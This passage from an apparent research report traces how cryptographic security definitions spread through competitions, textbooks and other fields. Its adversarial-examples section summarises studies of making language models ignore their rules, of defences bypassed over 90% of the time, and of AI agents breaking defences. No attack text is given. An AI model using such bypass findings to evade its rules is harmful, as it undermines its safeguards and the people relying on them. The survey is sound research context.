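NIST described each definition as "a statement of what NIST will consider to be a relevant attack." It did not require proofs, though it promised to consider them. The definitions therefore mainly settled arguments between designers and attackers. An entrant whose scheme did not meet a definition could not defend it by replying that the attacker had failed to find the secret key.

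NIST also let entrants assume that an attacker obtains no more than 2⁶⁴ decryptions or signatures. An attacker can compute privately on as many machines as it can afford, but only the owner of the secret key can supply decryptions or signatures. A server that decrypted a billion ciphertexts a second would take 585 years to reach the limit. NIST estimated that finding a 128-bit AES key, which an attacker can do privately, takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. A definition that set the same limit on computation as on decryptions or signatures would either exclude realistic attackers or require protection against impossible ones.

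The limit matters for Kyber, which very occasionally decrypts a correct ciphertext to the wrong key. Such failures can reveal something about the secret key. PQShield (2026), a company that evaluated ML-KEM for the Japanese government's CRYPTREC project, gives the chance of a failure as between 2⁻¹³⁹ and 2⁻¹⁷⁴, depending on the version. Even at the higher rate, the chance that 2⁶⁴ ordinary ciphertexts produce a single failure is about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹³⁹ = 2⁻⁷⁵. (Attackers can search for ciphertexts that are more likely to fail, so designers have to analyse those separately.)

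NIST set the required difficulty of an attack by comparison with AES, the winner of its first competition. Breaking an entry in the lowest of five strength categories had to be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key, and breaking one in the highest at least as hard as finding a 256-bit key. This avoided an argument about how fast quantum computers will be, since a faster computer would also make AES easier to break.

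NIST also wanted schemes that survive misuse, such as coding errors and faulty random numbers. It called this property desirable but "ill-defined" and did not require it.

### Which came first?

The definitions in these calls were already years old. Rackoff and Simon had published their definition of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks 25 years before the post-quantum call, and the definition for signatures was 32 years old by then. NIST's AES call listed, as one security factor, how hard it is to tell a cipher from a random permutation, which theorists had defined in the 1980s. The definition of authenticated encryption with associated data was complete by 2006, seven years before CAESAR began. The DES call came before any of these definitions and didn't lead to one, but its evaluation was too closed to be a fair test of what competitions can do.

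Competitions mostly spread and tested definitions that theorists already shared. They did this well because they brought together people who didn't otherwise need to agree. A team from a telephone company and a team of cryptanalysts had to make claims about the same security game, and governments and engineers went on to use its terms. PQShield's report for Japan, for example, uses the same abbreviations as NIST's call. The AES competition may also have helped persuade cryptanalysts that distinguishing a cipher from a random permutation counts as a break, since the call included that criterion and cryptanalysts were the main participants.

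Schemes entered in competitions also attracted far more attacks than they would have otherwise. Bernstein says in *Cryptographic competitions* that the AES competition is generally seen as having given a "tremendous boost" to researchers' understanding of block ciphers. He runs competitions himself, but the number of entries broken in the first rounds supports his claim.

There are some counterexamples. Smid reports that people discovered new desirable properties of hash functions during the SHA-3 competition. CAESAR is a clearer one, because its organisers changed the inputs to an authenticated cipher. Rogaway's definition has one number that the sender must never reuse, whereas Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR call for submissions, final* (2014) has two, one public and one secret. A secret number is useful if, for instance, the sender uses a counter and doesn't want to reveal how many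 messages came before. No existing definition covered secret numbers, so in 2013 Chanathip Namprempre, Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton wrote a new definition to fit a draft of the call, though few entrants used the secret number.

### What if the sender reuses a number?

CAESAR's organisers left entrants to decide how much security a cipher should keep when a sender reuses a number meant to be used only once. A cipher could lose all security, reveal only that somebody had encrypted exactly the same inputs twice, or offer something in between, as long as its designers specified what.

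Rogaway and Shrimpton had defined the strict version in 2006. It requires every part of the ciphertext to depend on the whole message, so the sender has to read the entire message before sending anything. This is a problem for a long video or a device with little memory. In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks proposed a weaker definition for "online" ciphers, which output each encrypted block before reading the next block of the message. Their definition also allows a cipher to reveal whether two messages begin with the same blocks. Several CAESAR entrants claimed to meet this definition.

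Rogaway and three colleagues argued in 2015 that the 2012 definition lets a cipher reveal too much. Suppose a block holds four digits, the sender keeps reusing a number meant to be used only once, and an attacker can put text of its choice in front of a secret PIN, 7294. The attacker chooses 000, so the first block is 0007. It then asks for encryptions of 0000, 0001 and so on until one matches the encrypted first block, and learns that the PIN starts with 7. Next it chooses 00, so the first block is 0072, and tries 0070 to 0079. Each digit takes at most 10 attempts, so the whole PIN takes at most 40 instead of 10,000. A cipher can meet the 2012 definition and still allow this attack.

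In late 2016, with 15 of the 57 entries left, Rogaway wrote that people still disagreed about how to define both ideas and how much overhead they require. The committee never resolved the disagreement. For users who want protection against such mistakes, it recommended Deoxys-II, which meets the strict definition, and as a second choice COLM, an online cipher. The competition made the disagreement more urgent because entrants' chances depended on it, but five years of analysis could not show which guarantee was worth its overhead.

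### Disputes over the winners

Some cryptographers thought NIST should have chosen Serpent rather than Rijndael as AES because Serpent had a larger security margin, meaning it repeated its basic step many more times than anyone could attack. NIST's final *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal et al., 2001) rated Serpent's margin high and Rijndael's only adequate. But Serpent was slower in software.

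Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, argued that this comparison was unfair to ciphers with a larger safety margin. On his computer, Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block and Serpent took 1,800. When he gave each cipher only the repetitions he thought it needed, 8 for Rijndael and 17 for Serpent, the times were 1,021 and 956. Better programs soon cut the full versions to 320 and 800 cycles, which puts Rijndael ahead with either the full or the reduced number of repetitions. The security definition could not settle the dispute, because both ciphers seemed to meet it and the disagreement was about how much speed to give up in case of a future attack. Nobody has since found a practical attack on the full Rijndael.

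The evaluators missed a weakness in how people would program AES. Fast AES programs look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, and a computer fetches recently used entries more quickly. NIST thought such lookups were safe from timing attacks, but by 2005 Bernstein and others had recovered AES keys by measuring how long encryption took.

A requirement can be hard to remove once it is in a competition's call for submissions. NIST had required that finding an input for a given 512-bit SHA-3 output take about 2⁵¹² steps, far more than any attacker could perform. In 2013, after Keccak had won, NIST proposed a lower target that would make Keccak faster, and its designers supported the change. Then newspapers reported on Dual EC, and many people became suspicious of any weakening of a standard. NIST went back to the original figure.

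### The NSA's advice

Smid writes that NIST had generally relied on the NSA to judge the strength of algorithms. Before starting the AES competition, his team checked that the NSA had no objection. They also considered what to do if the NSA privately reported a classified weakness in an entry, since they would have to reject the entry without giving a reason. They discussed this with the NSA, found no good answer and hoped it wouldn't happen. The NSA never reported such a weakness, and it chose not to enter a cipher.

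A public competition makes it harder to slip in a weak cipher, but it can't reveal what an intelligence agency knows and keeps secret, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis. The best reassurance about AES came in 2003, when the NSA approved it for classified information, up to top secret with the longer keys. The agency would have seriously endangered American secrets if it had known of a practical attack.

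*Some Thoughts on Community, Responsibility, and Standards* (Rogaway, 2016) quotes a stricter rule that Rivest proposed in a 2014 report to NIST, after the Dual EC affair. If the NSA would not say which standards it knew to be weak, people should treat any standard with significant NSA input as "tainted" unless it had a proof of security that the wider community accepted. CAESAR required entrants to explain how somebody could hide a weakness in their cipher and to declare that they had not hidden one. A dishonest designer could sign that declaration, but would find it harder to explain an odd design choice to a committee of experts.

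### Late breaks

A competition's deadline can pass before anyone finds an attack on a candidate. The public had nine months to comment on the AES finalists. European evaluators complained that this was very little compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES.

In the same 2016 slides, Rogaway said it was too early to work on post-quantum standards. Six years later, researchers had broken at least two of the 15 third-round schemes, Rainbow and SIKE. NIST had not standardised either, so in that sense the process worked, but Rainbow was one of only three signature finalists. Waiting was also risky, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them after getting a quantum computer.

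Two of the three signature schemes that NIST selected in 2022 rely on lattices, so a single mathematical discovery could affect both. NIST therefore asked for more signature schemes that year, as The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) reports. It accepted 40, then narrowed them to 14 in October 2024 and nine in May 2026. The third round should take about two years, so a choice is unlikely before 2028.

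Four of the nine (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA) belong to the same family as Rainbow. A fifth, SQIsign, uses maps between elliptic curves, as SIKE did. Its current version relies on the theorem by Kani that Castryck and Decru used to break SIKE.

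## How did textbooks and courses spread the definitions?

Most entrants to NIST's post-quantum competition had probably learned the definition of IND-CCA2 (indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack) as students. Rackoff and Simon's definition dates from 1991, but for years afterwards students would have had trouble finding it in printed textbooks.

### Books about schemes

Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1994) was probably the best-known cryptography book of the 1990s. It described many algorithms and protocols and printed source code for some of the ciphers. The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (1996), by Alfred Menezes, Paul van Oorschot and Scott Vanstone, was more mathematical, but its chapter on public-key encryption covered semantic security only after describing RSA and four other schemes. A programmer could use either book to implement RSA, but got little practice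 in stating what a new scheme should achieve.

Teachers who wanted to cover definitions had to look beyond their main textbook. Katz's reading list for a 2002 course, the University of Maryland's *Textbooks and Suggested Readings*, gives Douglas Stinson's *Cryptography: Theory and Practice* as the main text but notes that it omits some lecture topics. The list recommends Schneier for writing software, and free lecture notes by Goldwasser and Bellare for definitions and theory.

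### Goldreich's unfinished book

Goldreich wrote lecture notes in 1989 that covered one-way functions, pseudorandom generators, zero-knowledge proofs, encryption and signatures. In 1991 and 1992 he drafted textbook chapters on the first three topics, but then made very little progress. Goldreich (1995) explains in *Foundations of Cryptography (Fragments of a Book)* that he released the chapters unfinished because he didn't want readers to wait for the rest. He expected the released chapters to be full of small mistakes.

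The finished book came out in two volumes, in June 2001 and May 2004. In its preface, Goldreich divides solving any cryptographic problem into a definitional stage and a constructive stage. He argues that a designer can't list everything an attacker might do, and should instead describe an ideal version of the task and require the real scheme to imitate it.

The first volume of Goldreich's *Foundations of Cryptography* covers neither encryption nor signatures, and Goldreich warned teachers that it could not support a complete course alone. Tromer also complained about this in *Eran Tromer's Book Reviews*. He had been the teaching assistant when Goldreich and Goldwasser taught the subject in the winter of 2001–02. Their students used the old fragments of the book, the new first volume, drafts of the second, and Goldwasser and Bellare's notes.

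*Lecture Notes on Cryptography* (Goldwasser and Bellare, 2001) accompanied a one-week summer course at MIT that ran from 1996 to 2001. Its 283 pages combine material from courses that Goldwasser and Bellare had taught separately. Bellare and Rogaway wrote another set of notes for graduate students, focused on concrete security and block ciphers. Michael Luby's *Pseudorandomness and Cryptographic Applications* (1996) was a printed book, but it mainly covered what can be built from one-way functions.

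In 2007 Katz and Lindell published *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a textbook for undergraduates as well as graduate students that presents formal definitions, precise assumptions and proofs as the three principles of the subject. Free books followed, including Boneh and Shoup's *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2016) and Rosulek's *The Joy of Cryptography* (2021).

### From paper to book

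The table gives the first full treatment of four definitions among the printed books above.

| Definition | First paper | Printed book | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption against an eavesdropper | 1982 | Goldreich, volume 2 (2004) | 22 |
| Pseudorandom generator | 1982 | Luby (1996) | 14 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 1985 | Goldreich, volume 1 (2001) | 16 |
| Encryption against chosen-ciphertext attack | 1991 | Goldreich, volume 2 (2004) | 13 |

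These lags depend on what counts as a textbook treatment. The *Handbook* stated a version of semantic security in 1996, and counting it would cut the first lag to 14 years. Goldreich's 1989 notes covered the first three topics four to seven years after the papers. Students at MIT could hear about secure encryption from Goldwasser and Micali almost at once. The long delay affected people with no connection to such a course.

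### What textbook authors decide

Textbooks and courses differ in what they teach first. Goldreich's plan for a 28-lecture course begins with one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and zero-knowledge proofs, and reaches encryption in lecture 16. This order suits a theorist who wants to know what follows from the weakest assumption. In MIT's 2001 course, according to the surviving lecture list, students defined the security of public-key encryption in the second lecture. Boneh and Shoup start on encryption in their second chapter, and Katz and Lindell leave the constructions from one-way functions for a later, optional chapter.

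Authors also decide which version of a definition students see as normal. Goldreich's second volume puts chosen-ciphertext attack in a section marked as advanced, so a student on the basic course might learn only about eavesdroppers. Boneh and Shoup give it its own chapter, which fits current opinion among researchers. *Public-Key Encryption and Security Notions*, a survey chapter, calls security against this attack the de facto standard for public-key encryption.

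Rosulek went further and rewrote the definitions in a uniform style. One of his students had told the class that the course wasn't exactly a lot of maths, but "somehow even worse". Rosulek thinks the course is hard because it is abstract. A teacher can demonstrate a sorting algorithm on a list of numbers, but a good cipher's output looks like junk, and looking at it doesn't explain why the cipher is secure. So he writes almost every definition as two small programs that accept the same requests, and the adversary is any program that tries to tell them apart.

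Rosulek's format, in which an adversary tries to tell two programs apart, works even for forgery. One program checks authentication tags properly and the other rejects every tag. An adversary that can forge a tag can tell which program it has, because only the first will accept the forgery. Rosulek admits that he never found a good way to fit one standard property of hash functions into the format.

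Exercises teach students to look for gaps. In a standard one, students decide whether a secure pseudorandom generator with a 200-bit seed is still secure if the first 100 bits of the seed are always zero and the rest are random. It may not be, even though nobody can guess 100 random bits. A secure generator can be changed to output only zeros whenever its seed begins with 100 zeros. The changed generator still meets the definition, because a random 200-bit seed begins that way with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but with the half-zero seeds it always outputs only zeros.

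### One definition in three books

Katz and Lindell define security against chosen-ciphertext attack by adding decryption requests to the game in which an adversary names two messages, such as "yes" and "no", and tries to tell which one was encrypted. The adversary can request decryptions before it names the messages and after it receives the ciphertext, but it can't request the decryption of that ciphertext.

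In *Asymmetric Encryption*, a chapter of their notes, Bellare and Rogaway give the adversary a box that accepts pairs of messages. The box either always encrypts the left message or always encrypts the right one, and the adversary must work out which. Rosulek introduces the idea with shared keys, so his adversary has no public key. He uses two programs that differ only in whether they encrypt the left or the right message.

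| | Katz and Lindell | Bellare and Rogaway | Rosulek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of messages | One | Any number | Any number |
| If the adversary submits a forbidden ciphertext | The rules don't allow it | It gets the decryption, but its final answer counts as 0 | It gets an error |
| Measure of security | Chance of a right answer is at most ½ plus a negligible amount | Advantage, with no fixed threshold | Advantage must be negligible |

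Most of these differences are harmless. Allowing q pairs instead of one multiplies the adversary's advantage by at most q, by the hybrid argument. The different penalties for a forbidden request are also nearly equivalent, since an adversary can keep a list of the ciphertexts it has received and avoid submitting them.

Bellare and Rogaway explain at greater length why anyone should want this definition. They describe an employee who goes to lunch and leaves a computer unlocked, so that an intruder can decrypt messages for an hour but can't copy the key. They concede that the story is artificial, and that it is hard to imagine an attacker who can decrypt every ciphertext except one. Their better argument is that proofs about login and key-exchange protocols require the encryption scheme to have exactly this property. They also think a clear definition that is too strong is safer than one that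 later turns out to be too weak.

### Versions that were not equivalent

The usual summary of chosen-ciphertext security leaves unclear whether the ban on decrypting the challenge ciphertext applies from the start of the game or only after the adversary has received it. The timing seems not to matter, because an adversary can hardly ask about a ciphertext it hasn't seen.

In 2009 Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz showed that definitions of chosen-ciphertext security are not all equivalent, because they differ in how they ban the attacker from having the challenge ciphertext decrypted. Koblitz and Menezes quote their warning about "minor" definitional "details" in notions everyone had considered settled.

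An artificial example shows how a scheme can be secure under one version of the definition but not the other. It modifies a scheme that is secure under both. The receiver also picks a long secret number w and publishes f(w), where f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. To encrypt a message M, the sender first computes f(M). If the result equals f(w), then M must be w, and the ciphertext is the single digit 0. Otherwise the sender encrypts M with the original scheme and puts a 1 in front of the result. The receiver decrypts 0 to w.

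An adversary can now attack as follows:

1. Before naming any messages, it asks for the decryption of 0 and learns w.
2. It names two messages, w and some other number of the same length.
3. If the ciphertext it receives is 0, it answers "w". Otherwise it answers with the other message.

If the ban applies only after the adversary has received its ciphertext, this attack breaks no rule and always succeeds. If the ban covers the whole game and an adversary who breaks it loses, the attack succeeds only half the time, which is no better than guessing. When the coin toss selects w, the ciphertext is 0, which the adversary has already had decrypted, so it loses. It wins only when the toss selects the other message. Without the early request, it would have to reverse f to find w. The scheme therefore meets the second version of the definition but not the first.

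The trick, as in the exercise about seeds, is to change a secure scheme on an input that almost never comes up, then find a way to make it come up. No sensible designer would publish such a scheme. Also, no similar attack works against the key-encapsulation mechanisms that most entrants submitted to NIST, because the adversary can't choose what goes into the ciphertext.

All three books in the table apply the ban only to ciphertexts the adversary has already received. Bellare and Rogaway's wording is the least clear. It covers ciphertexts "previously returned" to the adversary, which most naturally means returned before the request, but the experiment checks this only at the end, when every ciphertext has been returned. A student using any of these books would probably have learned the stronger version without knowing there was a choice.

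In 2004, Rogaway wrote that a good definition is robust, meaning that people can vary the details and keep the central idea. The 2009 result fits this fairly well, since only a contrived scheme separates the versions. But a proof uses one exact version, and a reader who combines theorems from two papers needs to know that both use the same version. Researchers have continued to compare the alternatives. In 2020, Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues argued in *Revisiting (R)CCA Security and Replay Protection* that a definition should be judged by whether it makes a particular application secure, because an overly strong one can lead to needlessly slow schemes.

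### Did textbooks cause the agreement?

Among researchers, textbooks mostly recorded an agreement that already existed. The leading conferences expected definitions and proofs by the late 1990s, and RSA's company adopted OAEP for its claimed resistance to chosen-ciphertext attacks. Both happened years before Goldreich's second volume or Katz and Lindell's book appeared. Rogaway thinks the main measure of a definition's worth is how many people and papers use it. A textbook author who has to choose a definition will usually go by the same measure, and so will pick one that is already widely used.

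Lecture notes are more likely to have caused some of the agreement, because they circulated while the definitions were still new, and the people who wrote the notes had often written the definitions too. But the same small group produced the notes, the courses and the papers, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

Printed books mattered more for people outside that group. By 2014 the reading list for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Network and Computer Security*, a general security course, included the first three chapters of Katz and Lindell, which cover the definition of secure encryption. Stanford's *Course Syllabus* (2023) lists sections of Katz and Lindell and chapters of Boneh and Shoup for the same lecture, which only works if the two books agree on most things. The definitions still haven't reached every textbook. In 2024 a lecturer at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro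 wrote a handout, *Formal Models for Cryptography*, because the course textbook left out formal security models. The handout referred students who wanted more to Katz and Lindell.

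## Would the same definitions have appeared anyway?

The cryptography textbooks by Katz and Lindell, Boneh and Shoup, and Rosulek give nearly the same definitions. Perhaps any competent group of cryptographers would have arrived at them, or perhaps a few people trained at Berkeley and MIT wrote down what interested them and everyone else followed. Anyone who hopes to repeat the process in another field needs to know which, because only the conditions that caused the agreement are worth copying.

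### Discovered or invented?

Goldreich comes closest to the first view. In his 2006 essay he argues that cryptographers need rigorous definitions more than other scientists do, because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer didn't expect. The designer can therefore assume limits on the attacker's computing power but not on its strategy.

He gives two examples of definitions that fail. The first requires only that nobody can find the secret key, so a cipher that ignores its key and sends every message unchanged meets it. The second requires only that nobody can recover the whole message, so a cipher that encrypts only the second half of each message meets it. People proved that schemes met such definitions, and others later broke them. These counterexamples are so simple that any group of cryptographers would probably have found them and then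 moved towards something like semantic security.

Rogaway took the opposite view in a talk at Eurocrypt in 2009. He argued that cryptographers' work depends less on their subject than on the tastes and assumptions of their community. He writes that physicists on another planet would presumably also find quarks, because quarks are real, but he doubts that cryptographers there would arrive at the same definition of encryption.

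Rogaway's main evidence is the rule that secure encryption must involve randomness. When he and Bellare wrote their 1997 definition for shared keys, they saw no alternative to this rule. Authenticated encryption later replaced the random bits with a number that never repeats, and Rogaway now calls the old rule "pure construction".

The example supports only the weaker claim that cryptographers dropped their assumption about where the variation comes from. They kept the requirement that ciphertexts must not reveal when a message is repeated. Under the later definition, encrypting the same message twice still gives unrelated ciphertexts, because the number has changed. Public-key encryption still needs randomness for the reason Goldwasser and Micali gave.

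Rogaway's example about hash functions is stronger. A collision is a pair of inputs with the same output. If a hash function has 160-bit outputs, some 161-bit inputs must collide, since there are twice as many inputs as outputs. So a short program that prints a collision exists, even if nobody knows how to write it, and no single hash function can satisfy a definition that says no efficient adversary can find one. Ivan Damgård concluded in 1987 that theorists had to study whole families of hash functions, with a key that selects one at random. As a student, Rogaway thought this was incontrovertible, although practical hash functions such as SHA-1 have no key. In 2006 he pointed out that theorists could keep the single function and change their theorems instead, an option few people had noticed in almost twenty years. A theorem can give an explicit method for turning any attack on a protocol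 into a collision, so anyone who has the attack can print the collision.

Goldreich and Rogaway agree more than Rogaway suggests when he calls Goldreich's essay "decidedly realist". Goldreich says that cryptography is a science partly because most cryptographers think of themselves as scientists, which is a fact about a community. He calls polynomial time a convenient convention that the theory could do without, and he says that the most basic concepts hold their place because of intuition. Rogaway, in turn, accepts that a good definition has a robust core. They disagree mainly about how much of a definition belongs to this core.

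Independent discoveries suggest that a fairly large core of the definitions would have appeared anyway. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, discovered NP-completeness at about the same time as Cook, so complexity theory would probably have existed without the Americans. Goldwasser and Micali started from two different ideas of secrecy and proved that one implies the other, and Yao did the same for two ideas of randomness. But GCHQ's staff discovered public-key encryption in secret and didn't define its security, so people can invent the schemes without thinking of the definitions.

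### Two communities, one problem

Researchers on login protocols provide a better test, because they worked on a cryptographic problem largely apart from the main cryptography conferences. In 1981 Danny Dolev and Yao proposed a model in which messages are symbols that obey a few rules. A ciphertext reveals its message to anyone with the right key and nothing to anyone else. The adversary controls the network and may apply the rules in any order. A protocol fails if the adversary can derive a secret. The model has no probabilities and no limit on computing time, so a computer can often search it for attacks.

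At the end of the 1980s Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic of belief for the same purpose. In this logic, for example, if Alice believes that only she and Bob know a key, and she receives a message encrypted with it that she didn't send, she may conclude that Bob once sent it. Their logic was the most popular approach when Rogaway arrived at IBM, though most people working on such protocols didn't call themselves cryptographers.

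This community had a formal language, its own meetings, practical demand and a habit of breaking protocols, yet it produced quite different definitions. Yao's part in it fits especially poorly with the view that definitions are discovered, because within about a year he used symbols without probabilities to model protocols and probabilities to define pseudorandom generators.

The different definitions also caught different errors. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack on a public-key protocol that Needham and Schroeder had published in 1978. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had analysed it with their logic and missed the attack, which works even if the encryption is perfect:

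1. Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, who is a legitimate user but dishonest.
2. Mallory decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him, so Bob thinks Alice is calling.
3. Bob replies with a random number that only Alice can decrypt. Mallory forwards the reply to her.
4. Alice thinks the reply came from Mallory, so she decrypts the number and sends it to him. He can now answer Bob as Alice.

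The logic assumed that everyone in a conversation was honest. Lowe soon showed that a computer could find the attack in a symbolic model.

In 2000 Abadi and Rogaway connected the two approaches. They proved that if two messages look the same under a set of symbolic rules, no efficient adversary can tell them apart when the encryption meets a strong computational definition. The theorem excludes some odd cases, such as a key encrypted under itself. The two groups had described security in different terms, but their answers agreed under some conditions, and neither side of the argument alone predicts that combination.

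### Regional habits

Rogaway also points to geography. Provable security dominated cryptography in the United States, where most academic cryptographers came from theoretical computer science. In Europe the main influences were combinatorics, coding theory and electrical engineering. Few American academics worked on the cryptanalysis of shared-key ciphers, which flourished in Europe, Israel and Japan. He attributes this to institutional traditions and the interests of funding agencies.

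These differences determined how many people worked on each problem but had less effect on the content of the definitions. Cryptanalysts did not develop a rival definition of a secure block cipher and eventually accepted the theorists' definition. The regions also overlapped too much to count as separate experiments. In Israel, Biham and Shamir developed attacks on ciphers, and the Weizmann Institute had one of the main groups working on definitions.

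The topics cryptographers left out are a clearer sign of local taste. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, is a cryptographic system in any ordinary sense, but a separate group of privacy researchers, with its own conferences, does most of the work on it. Rogaway sees no good reason for the split and can easily imagine a history in which privacy was much more central to the field.

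### Differential privacy

Statisticians want to publish facts about a population without revealing facts about individuals, and for a long time they relied on removing names. In the 1990s Massachusetts released state employees' hospital records with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney found the governor's records by matching the postcodes, birth dates and sexes in the data with a voter list. She and Pierangela Samarati then proposed that every published combination of such details should fit at least k people. But if all k people have the same illness, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the neighbour's illness. Others patched this rule, but the patched versions had gaps too. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an agency that answers too many questions too accurately lets an attacker reconstruct almost all of its database.

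In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition now known as differential privacy. A publishing procedure M meets it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person's data was included. Suppose a survey asks whether you have taken drugs, and you toss a coin before you answer. If it lands heads, you tell the truth. If it lands tails, you toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability ¾ and anyone else with probability ¼. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate the number of drug users, because half the answers are honest. Stanley Warner proposed a similar survey method in 1965,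 so the technique was 41 years older than the definition.

Dwork also showed that semantic security doesn't carry over to statistical databases. An insurer who reads a study finding that smoking causes cancer learns something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study. Differential privacy therefore compares what people can learn with and without one person's data.

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after it attacked its own 2010 tables and reconstructed correct records for 46% of the population. For the data used to draw voting districts, it set ε at 19.61 in total, with a tiny extra allowance for failure. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formal guarantee is very weak by itself, although real attackers may do much worse than it allows. Users of the data complained about the noise, and Alabama sued. They could argue about the value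 of ε because it was published, but the definition doesn't determine what that value should be.

Researchers and several large institutions came to share the definition of differential privacy within about fifteen years, without a fight with an intelligence agency or a competition to choose it. But the definition didn't arise independently of cryptography. Dwork had worked on definitions of encryption since about 1990, and she and her three coauthors presented their paper at the Theory of Cryptography Conference. It is encouraging that people trained in cryptography could apply the method to a new subject, but this case can't show that statisticians would have found the definition without them.

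### Adversarial examples

In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. People who studied these "adversarial examples" soon had a standard game with all the parts of a security definition. The adversary knows everything about the classifier, may change each colour value in the image (a number from 0 to 255) by at most 8, and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label.

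The field also rewarded attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven merely hid the information that attackers' search programs use. They fully defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. The field had written norms too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and others, set out how to test defences.

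Strong defences did not follow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 98 defended models from 2018 to 2024 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under a standard set of attacks with the limit of 8, the models were right 53.4% of the time on average, and the best was right 75.3% of the time. A cryptographer would call a cipher broken if attackers succeeded a quarter of the time. The best defended model also labelled only 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

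Commercial systems have the same weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images to fool publicly available models and found that the changes also fooled products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In hundreds of attempts on six models, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They deliberately used only basic techniques known for about a decade.

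Many of the same researchers have since turned to language models, where attackers try to make a model ignore its rules or its user's instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested old attacks or weak automatic ones. With images, a simple program finds attacks better than any person can. With language models, skilled people still did better than programs, so designers had no strong test that was easy to run.

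AI systems may eventually supply one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported that an AI agent could break 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research. Models have improved a lot since then, so both figures are probably out of date.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the move to language models made matters worse, because researchers replaced a clear problem they couldn't solve with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. One reply is that the old problem was always a toy problem and people are finally working on real security. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but think worst-case security has barely improved.

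One likely reason a precise definition helped cryptographers so much more is that they can build a scheme around a problem they believe is hard, and can give the honest user a secret key that the attacker lacks. In the standard game, a classifier has no secret, and it has to work on whatever pictures people take. Nobody has found a reduction from a hard problem to fooling a good classifier. Nasr and colleagues make the related point that a defence that fails after 24 hours of computation on a cluster of processors doesn't have the kind of hardness cryptographers rely on.

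Some defences do come with proofs. In randomised smoothing, for example, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label, which guarantees that changes below a certain size can't alter the result. But that size is usually small, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### What the cases can show

| Case | Formal language | Habit of breaking | Practical demand | Could anyone meet the definition? | Result |
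|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cryptography from 1982 | Complexity theory | Strong | Weak at first | Yes, if some problems are hard | Shared definitions |
| Protocol logics | Symbols and rules | Strong | Strong | Yes, if encryption is perfect | Different definitions, later partly connected |
| Cipher cryptanalysis in Europe, Israel and Japan | Statistics and algebra | Strong | Strong | Probably, but without proof | Accepted the theorists' definition |
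| Differential privacy | Taken from cryptography | Moderate | Strong | Yes, by adding noise | Shared definition, disputed numbers |
| Adversarial examples | Distances between images | Strong | Weak until recently | Only in part | Shared test, no strong defence |

The table is evidence against some simple explanations. Prestige for breaking things can't be enough, since researchers on adversarial examples had plenty of it. A precise definition is also not enough to produce secure systems. Competitions and conflict with intelligence agencies don't seem necessary for agreement, because differential privacy had neither when its definition spread. In cryptography itself, the competitions and most of the textbooks came too late to have caused the main definitions.

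It is much harder to show that any condition was necessary. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and this report has only five cases, several of which share people. The cases are also famous. A field that tried to define its goals and gave up would have left few papers and no name, so nobody knows how many such fields had the same advantages as cryptography.

Agreement most plausibly came from having both people trained to define a problem before solving it and a definition that somebody could meet early on. Goldwasser and Micali published a definition and a scheme that met it in the same paper, and so did Dwork and her coauthors. Researchers on adversarial examples agreed on a test when they had no method that passed it, and after a decade of failing it, many moved on to other problems. But people may instead settle on a definition because they can meet it,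 and stop looking for one closer to what users need.

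## Which of cryptography's institutions does alignment research have?

When Goldwasser and Micali published their definition of secure encryption, a few dozen people worked openly on cryptography and wrote fewer than 100 papers a year. Alignment research had passed that size by 2023, but it has no definition that most of its researchers share. It already has institutions that cryptographers took decades to build, including government testing bodies and paid outside evaluators. But these institutions mostly examine particular models and companies, and seldom study what a method guarantees in general.

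### From 34 papers to 1,282

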